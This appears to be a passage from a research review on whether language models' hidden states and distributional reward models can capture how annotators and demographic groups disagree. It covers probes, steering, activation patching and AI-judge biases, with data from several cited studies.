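If a future dataset does yield personal directions, a developer would want to know what they represent before using them in training. Eldagla and colleagues tried to work out what the population direction represents by comparing it with directions for eleven concepts, such as confidence and formatting. For each concept, they had a Claude model write pairs of responses that differed in that respect, then subtracted the average hidden state of one side from that of the other. They then measured the cosine between directions, which is 1 when two directions coincide, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

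To check the concept directions, they generated the text for six concepts again, using the same prompts but a different model.

| Concept | Cosine between the two models' directions |
|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.95 |
| Formatting | 0.93 |
| Diversity | 0.83 |
| Fluency | 0.78 |
| Confidence | 0.76 |
| Repetition | −0.25 |
| Average | 0.667 |

The two models' examples gave directions for repetition that pointed in partly opposite ways, although both sets of examples looked correct to the researchers. When they split one model's examples in half and computed a direction from each half, the cosines between the two directions were 0.85 to 0.99, so a shortage of examples cannot explain the disagreement. Each model's repetitive text apparently also differs from its ordinary text in other consistent ways. A developer could therefore conclude that annotators dislike repetition or that they like it,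 depending on which model wrote the examples.

The directions for "safety" and "values" also overlap, with a cosine of 0.98, so a direction that matches one almost automatically matches the other. The population direction best matched the one for "confidence", with a cosine of only 0.077. This was more than chance would produce, but it accounts for only 0.6% of the population direction's squared length.

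Cosines can also understate how similarly two directions score responses. The researchers fitted a population direction to each half of the annotators. The two directions had a cosine of 0.37, but their scores for response pairs had a correlation of 0.92. This is possible because responses vary much more along some dimensions than others. Suppose differences between responses have a standard deviation of 10 in one dimension and 1 in another, and the two dimensions are uncorrelated. The directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine of −0.8, but their scores have a correlation of 0.83 because both depend mainly on the first dimension.

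The researchers recommend reporting which model wrote the examples, or averaging the concept direction over several models. Testing each name on real response pairs, as Movva and colleagues did for their features, would also help. If a direction represents repetition, people who compare two responses should usually find the one that scores higher along it more repetitive, whichever model wrote the examples.

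## Reading group viewpoints from a language model's hidden states

The methods so far look for contested axes in annotators' recorded choices. Another approach looks for them in the language model's hidden states. The model's training text includes speeches, articles and arguments by people with many different views, so its hidden states may already contain directions along which groups differ. To look for one, researchers put the name of a person or group in the prompt and record the resulting hidden-state vectors. They then fit a linear probe that uses these vectors to predict a fact about the person or group, taken from an outside source such as a voting record or a survey, and test it on cases they left out of the fitting.

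*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) introduced OpinionQA, a collection of questions and answers from Pew Research Center surveys, and tested three ways of naming a group in the prompt. The prompt gave the group as the answer to an earlier survey question, described it in a short biography, or told the model to pretend to be a member.

Researchers also choose where in the network to record. Besides the full hidden state at each layer, many use the outputs of attention heads, the components that gather information from earlier tokens. Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, has 32 layers with 32 heads each. Each head outputs 128 numbers. The layer combines its heads' outputs and adds the result to the hidden state, which has 4,096 numbers.

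### A liberal–conservative direction

Kim and colleagues used the names of 552 US politicians, nearly all of them members of the Congress that sat from 2019 to 2021. Each prompt requested a statement by one politician and began the reply with "In 2019, [name] said that". The labels were DW-NOMINATE scores, which political scientists compute from lawmakers' votes on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The researchers fitted a separate probe to each attention head in Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b.

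In each model, the best head's predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the true scores of politicians left out of the fitting. Averaging the 32 best heads raised the correlation to between 0.86 and 0.89. Small nonlinear networks did no better overall than linear probes, and probes trained on shuffled scores reached a correlation of only about 0.15.

Party membership alone could produce most of this correlation. Suppose the two parties are equal in size and every Republican votes more conservatively than every Democrat. A probe that separated the parties perfectly but ordered the members of each at random would have a rank correlation of 0.75. Under the same assumptions, an overall correlation of 0.87 implies one of about 0.5 within each party. The probes therefore seem to detect differences between members of the same party, but much less precisely than the overall correlation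 suggests.

The models may also have memorised the scores, which are public. To check, Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without refitting them, to prompts that named 400 news outlets. The predictions correlated at 0.80, 0.76 and 0.72 with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, whose politically balanced panels judge each outlet's slant. Memorising lawmakers' scores could not produce this result, so the direction must represent something more general.

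The researchers then added multiples of the direction to the heads' outputs while the models wrote statements on nine issues, including abortion and gun control. GPT-4o, whose ratings closely matched those of ten human raters, rated the slant of 1,134 statements. The correlation between the multiple used and the slant of the text was 0.61 for Llama, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna. Adding the direction therefore affects what the models write, although this does not establish how reliably such steering works.

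A single political axis can also combine disputes that people treat as separate. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the example of France's National Front, which is commonly described as far right but supports left-leaning economic policies. In one layer of Llama-3-8B, they found that right-leaning statements for free markets partly overlapped with left-leaning statements for civil liberty. So they learned separate directions for economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions in eight open models. One liberal–conservative weight cannot represent an annotator who wants lower taxes and looser policing, because that annotator would need different weights on these directions.

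### Predicting a group's survey answers

Jahanparast, Hong and Chang, in *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?* (2026), predict whole distributions of answers instead of a single score. Each prompt names one of 22 demographic groups and asks a survey question, and a linear probe on the hidden state predicts the share of the group that chose each answer. The probes' predictions were 52–66% closer to the human distributions than the next-token probabilities that the models gave to each answer. The probes were competitive with fine-tuning and used nearly 300 times less compute.

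Information about group viewpoints emerges rapidly in the middle layers. *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?* reports that this information stops growing after about layer 15 of 32 but is still present in the last layer. The researchers therefore conclude that it is lost in the unembedding, the final matrix that turns the last hidden state into a score for every possible next token. Retraining only this matrix in a Llama model reduced output error by 62% on questions with two answers and 46% on questions with three.

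This test adds less than it appears to, because the unembedding matrix's rows for the answer options already act as a linear probe on the last hidden state. If such a probe works, retraining those rows on the same survey data should work too.

The size of the improvement also depends on how badly the outputs did. The researchers measured error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ_k π_k log(π_k / p_k)

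where π_k is the share of the group that gave answer k and p_k is the predicted share. Suppose 60% of a group say yes and the model's output gives "yes" a probability of 95%. The divergence is 0.56. A guess of 50/50, which requires no information about the group or the question, has a divergence of 0.02. It would count as an improvement of 96%. A large improvement over an overconfident output is therefore weak evidence about how much the hidden states contain, and still weaker evidence that they distinguish one group from another.

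Jahanparast and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of attention heads to find out which features carry the information. Some features were selective for particular groups, but the prompt names the group, so a feature that detects the word "Northeast" would also be selective. The researchers therefore switched off the features for the group in the prompt, switched on those for another group, and measured how far the output moved towards the model's own output for that other group. It moved 44% of the way on average, and 94% when they replaced the features for people without a high-school diploma with those for college graduates. The features thus influence which group's answer the model gives, but the measure does not show whether the new answer is closer to what real graduates think.

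Models may not always store group identity in separate features. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) examined a model that made credit decisions. Steering along a direction for race changed the decisions, but sparse autoencoders at four layers found no race-related features. The model may spread the information over many features, or the autoencoders' dictionaries may have been too small to isolate it.

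### The answer depends on how it is elicited

A model can also write out percentages when asked how a group would answer. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, compared these percentages with next-token probabilities on the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions. With three large open models, the two methods gave different most likely answers on 37% of questions.

The stated percentages were closer to the human distributions than the next-token probabilities were, scoring 0.84–0.88 compared with 0.77–0.80 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. But the most likely answers from the two methods were about equally close to the most common human answers. The stated percentages did better because they were more spread out. On a scale from 0 (complete certainty) to 1 (all answers equally likely), human answers averaged 0.77, stated percentages 0.83–0.87 and next-token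 probabilities 0.17–0.51.

A group whose members are evenly divided can therefore match a model well by default. When one model, OLMo, was not instructed to represent any country, the percentages it gave matched Mongolia second best out of 66 countries and regions. OLMo was trained on virtually no Mongolian text, but Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly across the options.

Liu and colleagues call the stated percentages the model's "knowledge", although these are also outputs and the study uses no probe. Their result still affects how to interpret Jahanparast and colleagues' comparison, because a probe that beats next-token probabilities by 52–66% might beat stated percentages by much less.

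Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Tokens*, estimate voting preferences from inside a model without training on voters' answers. They call the method mechanistic forecasting. It uses the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of each layer that follows the attention heads. For an input x, the MLP adds

MLP(x) = Σᵢ mᵢ(x) vᵢ

to the hidden state. The vectors vᵢ are fixed after training, and only the strengths mᵢ depend on the input.

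For every party, the researchers trained a linear probe on policy statements from voting-advice websites. They selected the vectors vᵢ that were unusually well aligned with the probe's direction, or unusually opposed to it, and kept those whose reversal made the party's name less likely in the output. They then gave the model descriptions of voters, or personas, built from attributes such as age, income and views on immigration. For persona p and party o, the score is

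A(p, o) = average over selected i of mᵢ(p) cos(vᵢ, W_o)

where W_o is the probe's direction. Averaging these scores over many personas and normalising them gives an estimate of, say, the age profile of a party's supporters.

Ball and colleagues tested seven models against surveys of national elections in six countries. The internal estimates were often closer to the survey results than next-token probabilities were. The gains were large and consistent for age, education and employment in the United States and Britain, and smaller for demographic attributes in New Zealand. Estimates by political orientation improved most in Britain and much less in the Netherlands.

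The researchers recommend the internal estimate when the output probabilities are spread over many categories. However, the regression behind this advice focuses on cases where the internal estimate had already performed better, so it is better evidence of how large the gains are than of when to expect them. The researchers also stress that the activations reflect statistical associations in the training data, and that the results do not show that a model has its own preferences.

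### Comparing distances between groups

A probe can predict each group's answers fairly well without capturing how the groups differ. If most groups answer a question similarly, a good prediction of the common answer will be close for all of them. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, therefore tests whether groups that give similar answers in surveys also have similar vectors in Mistral-7B.

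Robbani studied 169 groups, each defined by two attributes, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. The survey distance D between two groups measures how much their real answers differed in 15 waves of Pew surveys. It is the average Wasserstein distance over up to 300 questions that both groups answered. For one question, the Wasserstein distance is the least movement along the answer scale needed to turn one group's distribution of answers into the other's. If 10% of a group would have to move from "somewhat agree" to "strongly agree", the distance is 0.1.

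For the distances inside the model, Robbani wrote four short prompts for each group. One of them, for example, stated in a single sentence that a respondent was between 30 and 49 and a Democrat. The vectors came from the last token, and the distance between two groups is one minus the cosine of their vectors. The measure of fidelity is the rank correlation between the two lists of distances:

ρ = Spearman(D_survey, D_model)

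Suppose the survey distances are 0.1 between young and old Democrats, 0.4 between old Democrats and old Republicans, and 0.5 between young Democrats and old Republicans. If the model distances for the same pairs are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09, they are much smaller but in the same order, so ρ is 1. Swapping the first two model distances would lower ρ to 0.5.

The comparison uses no probe, so a match cannot come from fitting one to the survey answers. But Robbani scored 1,089 locations in the network, including all 1,024 attention heads, and with so many candidates some will match the survey by chance. In one control, Robbani randomly reassigned the group labels in the survey data, recomputed the correlation for every head, and kept the highest. Over 2,000 repetitions, the 95th percentile of these maxima was 0.34–0.46, depending on the attributes. The real maximum was higher for all six pairs of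 attributes.

Robbani also corrected the size of the correlations in two ways. The first was to choose the best head on three of the prompts and score it on the fourth. The second was to choose it on half of the groups and score it on the rest. The table gives the range of the two corrected estimates.

| Attributes that define the groups | Best head, corrected for selection | One fixed head, with word similarity removed | Effect of swapping the identity, as a share of the prediction error |
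|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.59–0.63 | 0.59 | 2.6% |
| Education and income | 0.58–0.63 | 0.35 | 1.0% |
| Religion and party | 0.50–0.52 | 0.59 | 1.6% |
| Race and party | 0.41–0.52 | 0.58 | 3.6% |
| Race and ideology | 0.30–0.41 | 0.37 | 9.2% |
| Race and religion | 0.21–0.32 | 0.23 | 1.2% |

The third column is a check on whether the model only reflects similarities between words. The prompts differ only in their identity words, and groups with similar names may hold similar opinions. Robbani measured the similarity of these words as distances in a small text encoder. These distances alone correlated with the survey at 0.21–0.64, with the highest correlations for education and income, whose categories have a natural order.

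Robbani used a partial correlation to remove the part of the match that word similarity can explain, testing the same layer 11 head for every pair of attributes. For education and income, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.35, so nearly half of the original match may come from wording. For race and religion, it was no longer significant (p = 0.056). The other four pairs kept clear correlations. Robbani measured word similarity with only one small encoder, and it might explain more of the remaining correlations if measured with a larger one.

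The arrangement is far from perfect even where it is clearest. Because of sampling error in the surveys and variation between prompts, even a perfect match would score only 0.84–0.96, and the fixed head reaches 39–74% of that limit. The ranking of attributes was similar in Qwen3-8B, an open model from another developer, and in two versions of it with extra training to simulate people. Race and religion was again the weakest pair, and in all three models it failed the test for selection, which it had passed in Mistral-7B.

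### Whether the model's answers depend on the group

If the model used this information, its survey answers should change with the group in the prompt. Robbani replaced the whole identity in the prompt and measured how far the predicted answers moved towards the new group's real ones. They moved by about 0.004, which is under 2% of the total prediction error of about 0.37. The table's last column comes from a larger set of questions, on which the average movement was 3.2% of the error. For an instruction-tuned Mistral, the movement was 3.9%. That model favoured the correct group more reliably, but its total error was nearly twice as large.

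Expressing the effect as a percentage of the error can make it look smaller than it is, because most of the error may be unrelated to differences between groups. On one question, the real answers of people aged 18–29 and 50–64 differed by 11 percentage points, and swapping the two identities moved the prediction by 1.7 points. The model therefore captured about 15% of the difference, which is poor but well above zero.

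Robbani then used activation patching, which replaces some of the vectors computed for one prompt with those from another. For each pair of attributes, the experiment used 12 pairs of groups and replaced the outputs of all 32 heads in one layer at the token that gives the identity. The effect was clearest for race and ideology at layer 11 (p = 0.002), where the patch recovered 42% of the effect of a full identity swap, but the arrangement of those groups matched the survey relatively poorly. For the best-matched pairs, age with party and education with income, no effect was significant after correction for the number of tests.

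Patching the single head from the table never shifted predictions significantly toward the real answers. For race and religion, it moved predictions away from the real answers on average, and it did worse than patching a random head in all 12 pairs. A developer who chose that head for steering because its distances match the survey would have made those predictions worse.

The missing effects are less conclusive. Twelve pairs give little statistical power, and patching one layer can fail if the model stores the same information in several layers. The distances were also measured on prompts without a survey question. Adding a question lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.10 for education and income, and from 0.67 to 0.39 for age and party. Part of the arrangement therefore disappears before the model answers, which could explain why the answers hardly depend on it. But even correlations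 measured with a question present did not predict where patching worked.

The last experiment fitted a probe to the 128 numbers from the fixed head. Its predictions were 21–31% closer to the real answers than the model's own. A baseline that ignored the group and used the average real answer of the other groups was much more accurate than the probe. For age and party, the baseline's error was 0.133, compared with 0.211 for the best probe and 0.300 for the model. The probe was trained on the other groups' answers to the same questions, so its advantage over the model may come mostly from learning how people in general answer each question.

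To isolate differences between groups, Robbani ranked the groups on each question and compared the predicted order with the real one. The correlation was between −0.05 and 0.07 for the head's probe and between 0.06 and 0.11 for the model's own answers. The highest correlation possible given sampling error was about 0.81–0.86.

This near-failure is compatible with correlations of 0.6 between distances, because the distances are unsigned averages over hundreds of questions. They can show that young Democrats and old Republicans often disagree, but not which group more strongly favours a particular policy. A contested axis also requires the sign, because an annotator's weight on it determines which response that person prefers.

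Identity does affect outputs in some tasks. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) found that models infer users' demographics from context and that these inferences shape career and activity recommendations. Robbani measured only the probabilities of answer letters in surveys. Kim and colleagues' steering worked on free text, which Robbani did not test. The patching experiments have so far covered only one model.

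### Detailed personas can become more alike

Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, found that adding detail to the descriptions of simulated people can make them less varied, though developers often add it to increase variety. The researchers began with personas defined by age and gender, then added education, decision style and background. Each persona answered the same subjective questions, such as what it thought of an advertisement. The researchers averaged the final-layer hidden states of each persona's answers into one vector and measured the distances between the personas' vectors.

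In a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average distance fell from 14.38 for the simplest personas to 5.90 for the most detailed. The researchers call this persona manifold collapse. The distance fell by 54–59% in three instruction-tuned models. Instruction tuning seems to strengthen the effect, since the distance fell by 23% in the base version of Qwen3-8B and by 54% in the tuned version. Rewording the personas barely changed the distances, and lengthening the descriptions without adding attributes did not reduce them steadily.

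These vectors come from the end of the network while the model is answering, whereas Robbani found the best match in attention heads at the end of a prompt that only states an identity. A model can arrange groups sensibly at one point in its processing and still produce nearly identical answers later. The two studies do differ on political identity. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that political identity and income often damaged simulations when combined with other attributes, but Robbani's fixed head arranged groups defined by party particularly well.

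They also compared simulated and human disagreement on political opinions, moral dilemmas and the appeal of websites. If the simulations preserved human differences, groups that disagree more in reality would also disagree more in simulation. The correlations ranged from −0.37, for GPT-4o on websites, to 0.30, for the base Qwen3-8B on political opinions. The correlations may be weak partly because the researchers selected pairs of groups that disagreed strongly, which narrows the range of human disagreement and tends to pull correlations toward zero. That could explain values near zero but not clearly negative ones.

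### What a successful probe can establish

All these prompts state whom the model should represent, so a probe can succeed by recognising the identity words. With 22 groups and enough training data, it could learn a separate correction for each name. How far researchers can rule this out depends on which cases they hold out of training. Kim and colleagues held out politicians, so their probes could not rely on having seen a name before. Jahanparast and colleagues held out questions, which tests whether the probe can predict opinions on new subjects, but not whether it can handle a new group. Robbani tested a probe on new groups with familiar questions, and it did worse than the baseline that ignored the group.

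If the prompt contained a person's writing instead of a group label, a probe could rely less on the group's name. It would have to infer the viewpoint from the text, though topics and dialect could still reveal the group.

Stereotypes are another difficulty, because a model learns about evangelicals or union members partly from what other people write about them. Comparing the model's representation of a group with survey answers can show whether it is accurate on average, but a probe trained on those answers can correct for distortions. For example, if the hidden states exaggerate the difference between two groups by a constant factor, the probe's fitted weights can shrink it. The probe's accuracy then shows that the hidden states contain useful information, but not that the model represents the groups accurately. Robbani's distances don't use fitted weights, but a rank correlation would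 also miss this exaggeration, because multiplying every distance by the same factor doesn't change their order.

Some of the mismatch between models and people seems to be systematic. Xia, Tang and Li (2025), in *Ideology as a Problem*, report that models arrange political ideology along a few dimensions that only partly match the human ones, and that the mismatch differs from model to model. They use a linear probe to measure the mismatch and to adjust the output layer towards a particular user's opinions.

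### From a named group to an annotator

Even a perfect probe for a group's survey answers would be far from enough to predict an individual annotator's choices. Like a soft label, the probe's output gives the share of the group holding each view but doesn't identify which members hold it. Demographics have been weak predictors of individuals' labels, and probes on group names have the same limit. Surveys also cover topics such as immigration or religion, while annotators most often disagree about verbosity and format, for which there may be no survey answers to check a probe against.

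Most of the probes here separate prompts that name different people, such as "a statement by" one senator or another, but a contested axis has to separate responses, so that the difference h_A − h_B has a projection on it. A direction found among names may not order texts by their content. Kim and colleagues offer some evidence that it can. When their models wrote essays without a named speaker, the probes marked a passage about a woman's right to decide about her own body as liberal and one that described abortion as ending a human life as conservative. However, these were selected examples, and the test did not involve anyone's preferences.

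Community Alignment could be used to run the missing test because it records who made each choice. A researcher could take the liberal–conservative direction from politicians' names, project both responses to each political prompt onto it, and fit one weight per annotator on part of that person's choices. If each annotator's weight predicted their remaining choices better than other annotators' weights did, the direction would capture stable differences between individuals as well as differences between the groups that a prompt can name.

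## Detecting that an item is contested

A developer sometimes only needs to know that people disagree, not which side each person takes. For example, to decide to ask a question before advising on the bakery, the assistant only has to recognise that people disagree about the advice. A single reward can't represent that disagreement, so several researchers have built reward models that output a distribution.

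### Rewards with a spread

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proposed two such models. In the first, the reward of a response follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The model treats the rewards of A and B as independent draws, so

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over the recorded choices. The second model gives each response a probability p(i) for each of several evenly spaced reward levels:

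P(A preferred to B) = Σ p_A(i) p_B(j) over all i > j, plus ½ Σ p_A(i) p_B(i)

The categories can put one peak at each end of the scale, which a normal distribution cannot do.

A Bradley–Terry model can't distinguish the original bakery split from a population of nearly indifferent people, but a model with variances can represent them differently. The table shows two normal distributions for the difference in reward between A and B. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, a larger difference of up to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything beyond that as a significant preference.

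| Difference in reward | Significantly prefer A | Slightly prefer A | Tie | Slightly prefer B | Significantly prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0.384, standard deviation 2 | 29% | 19% | 19% | 16% | 17% |
| Mean 0.096, standard deviation 0.5 | 0% | 21% | 67% | 12% | 0% |

If annotators must pick a side, both rows give A 57.6% of the choices, so the model can't learn from these choices alone which row is right. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove more generally that multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number changes no predicted choice. This scaling preserves the ranking of responses by variance, which a model could in principle learn by comparing each response with many others. But a response typically appears in only a few pairs, so the model has to estimate the response's variance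 from similar texts.

Fang and colleagues' remedy is to ask whether each response clears a low bar τ₁ and a high bar τ₂. If shares q₁ and q₂ of people say that it does, the standard deviation is

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂))

Suppose annotators' judgments of an item follow a normal distribution, with thresholds at 0 and 1. If 70% of annotators place the item above the lower threshold and 30% place it above the higher one, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.95. If the shares are 95% and 5%, the mean is still 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.30.

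Their model computes the variance by applying a smooth, positive function to w_v·h, where h is the response's hidden state. The vector w_v is therefore a direction for contestedness. However, Fang and colleagues trained the whole network together with w_v, so the model's success doesn't show that an ordinary model's hidden states contain such a direction. Their answers about the two bars also came from another reward model or an AI judge, which gave each response one score. Human disagreement entered only through the shares of annotators who preferred each response. With training data from MultiPref, adding the bars raised accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark from 73.2% to as much as 82.1%, but the stronger models' judgments may account for much of that gain.

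### A divided public or uncertain people

Even a correct variance has two possible sources:

variance of reward = variance between people's averages + average variance within a person

Only the first term measures contestedness. Repeated judgments can separate it from the second term, as in the bakery example, but anonymous choices can't. Siththaranjan and colleagues deliberately group the two under "hidden context", their term for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the model's input. Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators in PluriHarms ranged continuously in how inconsistent they were, with no separate group of bad annotators, so discarding a few careless ones would not remove the variation within people.

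Instructions can produce variance too. Annotators of HH-RLHF judged one part of the data for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the share of variation in reward that the text accounts for:

r² = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + average σ²)

For the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. The lower value on the combined data was a sign that the model's input lacked information, in this case the question annotators had been asked to answer. The spread was also useful for scoring responses to prompts designed to trick an assistant into harmful answers. The categorical model scored the harmful response above the safe one 32.1% of the time when they were compared by average reward, but 13.4% of the time when they were compared by the lowest 1% of each distribution.

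Variance alone also can't distinguish two opposing camps of annotators from a broad spread of opinion, since both can have the same variance. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes reward models that can predict a distribution of scores with several peaks, and reports that they do so more often for responses with polarised human ratings.

### How reward models score divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues studied diverging preferences by training reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They measured the probability a Bradley–Terry model gives to the response it scores higher, which is always at least 50%. Each dataset has one column for training on majority labels and one for training on every annotator's label.

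| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Most annotators declared a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Preferences diverged | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Each response had a significant preference in its favour | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

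Training on all labels made the models less confident, but about equally so for agreed and divided pairs. A Bradley–Terry model could have given the divided pairs smaller reward differences, as it did for ties. One possible reason it didn't is that the reward difference, w·(h_A − h_B), tends to be large when the hidden states differ a lot. Tied responses are probably alike, so their reward difference is small, but responses that divide people often differ a lot, for instance in length.

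Zhang and colleagues then trained distributional models. Their version of the mean-and-variance model learns from the strength of each preference, using the cut-offs in the bakery table, and allows the rewards of similar responses to be correlated. It flags a pair as divided when |μ_A − μ_B| is small compared with σ_A + σ_B. For HelpSteer2 they also trained a classifier that predicts how annotators' scores are spread across the five-point scale. The table reports AUROC (also called AUC) for detecting strongly divided pairs, where guessing gives 0.5.

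| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, from choices alone | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, from strength of preference | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five-point classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The models that used graded answers did best, as the bakery table would suggest, and they predicted preferences about as well as Bradley–Terry. But an AUROC of 0.648 is still weak detection. Each test set has only about 70 strongly divided pairs, which gives each AUROC a standard error of roughly 0.04, so the two mean-and-variance models can't be ranked on HelpSteer2.

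### AI judges and contested answers

Developers often use a language model as a judge to compare assistants. On MultiPref, Zhang and colleagues' judge chose a winner for 73.1% of pairs where annotators agreed on a preference and 73.8% of pairs where their preferences diverged, compared with 42.6% of pairs they rated as ties. Picking the majority's favourite may be what the judge was instructed to do, but its verdict doesn't show when many people would object.

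The judge's verdicts on contested items can penalise an assistant for following a reasonable policy. When annotators were divided between a response that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose the compliant response in 68.4% of cases and the refusal in 18.4%. For ambiguous requests, it scored responses that covered several interpretations 8.48 out of 10 on average, and those that asked for clarification 6.94.

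Zhang and colleagues used their five-point classifier to find contested prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by an LLM judge. They ranked the prompts by how likely the classifier considered extreme scores for five leading models' answers. Of the 50 most divisive prompts, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and 8 were underspecified. WildBench's judge always preferred compliance when the choice was between complying and refusing. A model asked for clarification on six of the underspecified prompts and lost on five of them. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing such prompts or evaluating them separately.

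*Artificial Hivemind* collected 25 human ratings per response and compared their average with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four AI judges. Each language model's score was based on the probability the model assigned to the response. All three kinds of score correlated substantially less with the human ratings on the responses that divided annotators most.

Some of that drop would occur even if the models judged every response equally well. Ratings spread over the whole scale tend to average near the middle, which leaves less variation for a model to predict. The averages are also noisier. If 25 ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5, the standard error of their mean is 0.28. The most contested 2% includes only 15 of the 750 responses.

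For pairs, the researchers measured disagreement as

1 − (larger number of votes for one response + ½ × ties) / all votes

A 60/40 split scores 0.4 and an even split scores 0.5, the maximum disagreement. But the score is also 0.5 if all 25 people declare a tie, even though they all agree.

### Predicting the spread of human labels

Developers could also ask a language model directly how divided people would be. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tests this on hate speech, three classes of emotion and preferences from HelpSteer2. If a share p of annotators gives a positive label, the variance is p(1 − p), which doesn't depend on which side is larger (20% and 80% give the same variance). The table shows the correlation between predicted and human variance for the best prompted model and for DeBERTa, a much smaller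 model fine-tuned on human label shares.

| Task | Best prompted model | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.461 | 0.554 |
| Negative emotions | 0.444 | 0.530 |
| Positive emotions | 0.274 | 0.336 |
| Ambiguous emotions | 0.183 | 0.289 |
| Preferences between responses | 0.230 | 0.020 |

The prompted figures are somewhat inflated, because each is the best of many combinations of model and prompt. DeBERTa may have failed on preferences because it was too weak to judge these texts at all, since it was also poor at predicting which response the majority preferred. Another possible explanation is that the human variance is noisy. Five annotators drawn from an evenly split public would vote 5–0 or 4–1 in 37.5% of cases.

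In 95% of comparisons, asking a model for a percentage was a better way to predict variance than sampling ten answers. Step-by-step reasoning usually helped ordinary chat models, but models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers did worse on the texts that divided annotators most, beating their ordinary counterparts in only 18% of comparisons. The researchers read 40 cases in which two DeepSeek models gave different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model assumed that annotators would all apply the guidelines in the same way, while the chat model considered differences in their backgrounds.

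Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, also found that reasoning can hurt, because the model starts to apply a rule for toxicity instead of estimating what people think. Their overall result is more favourable to language models. A single model estimate of the share of women who would find a comment toxic was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels. This usefully reduces the labelling needed, but the standard is not demanding, because on a comment that splits women 60/40, an average of four labels is typically off by 24 percentage points.

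Training on human ratings predicts disagreement better than prompting does for most of these tasks, but its accuracy is still limited. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026), trained models' predictions correlated at about 0.3 to 0.45 with the variance of human ratings on three datasets. The predictions clustered near the middle of the range, so they understated the difference between contested items and those annotators agreed on. Models that learned the whole distribution of ratings often ranked items by disagreement better than models that learned only the variance.

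Disagreement among language models is another possible signal that an item is contested. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models and three doctoral students classify 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. They measured disagreement among the models as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share that gave a positive label, so two dissenters among 13 models give 0.26. In the seven studies on which the students agreed more, model disagreement averaged 0.075 on texts where the students were unanimous and 0.250 where they split. In the other seven, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239.

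Much of this disagreement seems to have come from unclear instructions. When the researchers rewrote the guidelines for one study, agreement among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Labels from three students with similar training are also limited evidence of whether a text divides the public. If people split 60/40 on a text, three people chosen at random will all agree 28% of the time.

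Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, asked whether one model's stated probabilities are enough to detect contested items. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B each gave probabilities that each of 3,575 news sentences was factual, the writer's opinion or mixed. Five people had labelled every sentence. When a model called a sentence factual or opinion, a higher probability for that label generally went with a larger share of human votes for it. The "mixed" label showed no comparable trend, so a model's confidence in it was a poor indicator of human agreement.

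The model's full set of probabilities also matched the human votes more closely than its top label alone. On a measure where 0 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.130 with its probabilities and 0.259 with its top label. This comparison is weaker evidence than the trend within labels, because spread-out predictions match divided votes better by default, as they did for survey answers.

### Probing for contestedness

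All of these methods use a model's outputs or retrain its network. There is very little evidence on whether contestedness can be read from frozen hidden states. Jahanparast and colleagues came close to testing this with their probes for survey answers, since a predicted distribution of answers implies a level of disagreement. But their error measure does not show whether the probes rank questions by how divisive they are. No published study appears to have trained a linear probe to predict the spread of many people's labels.

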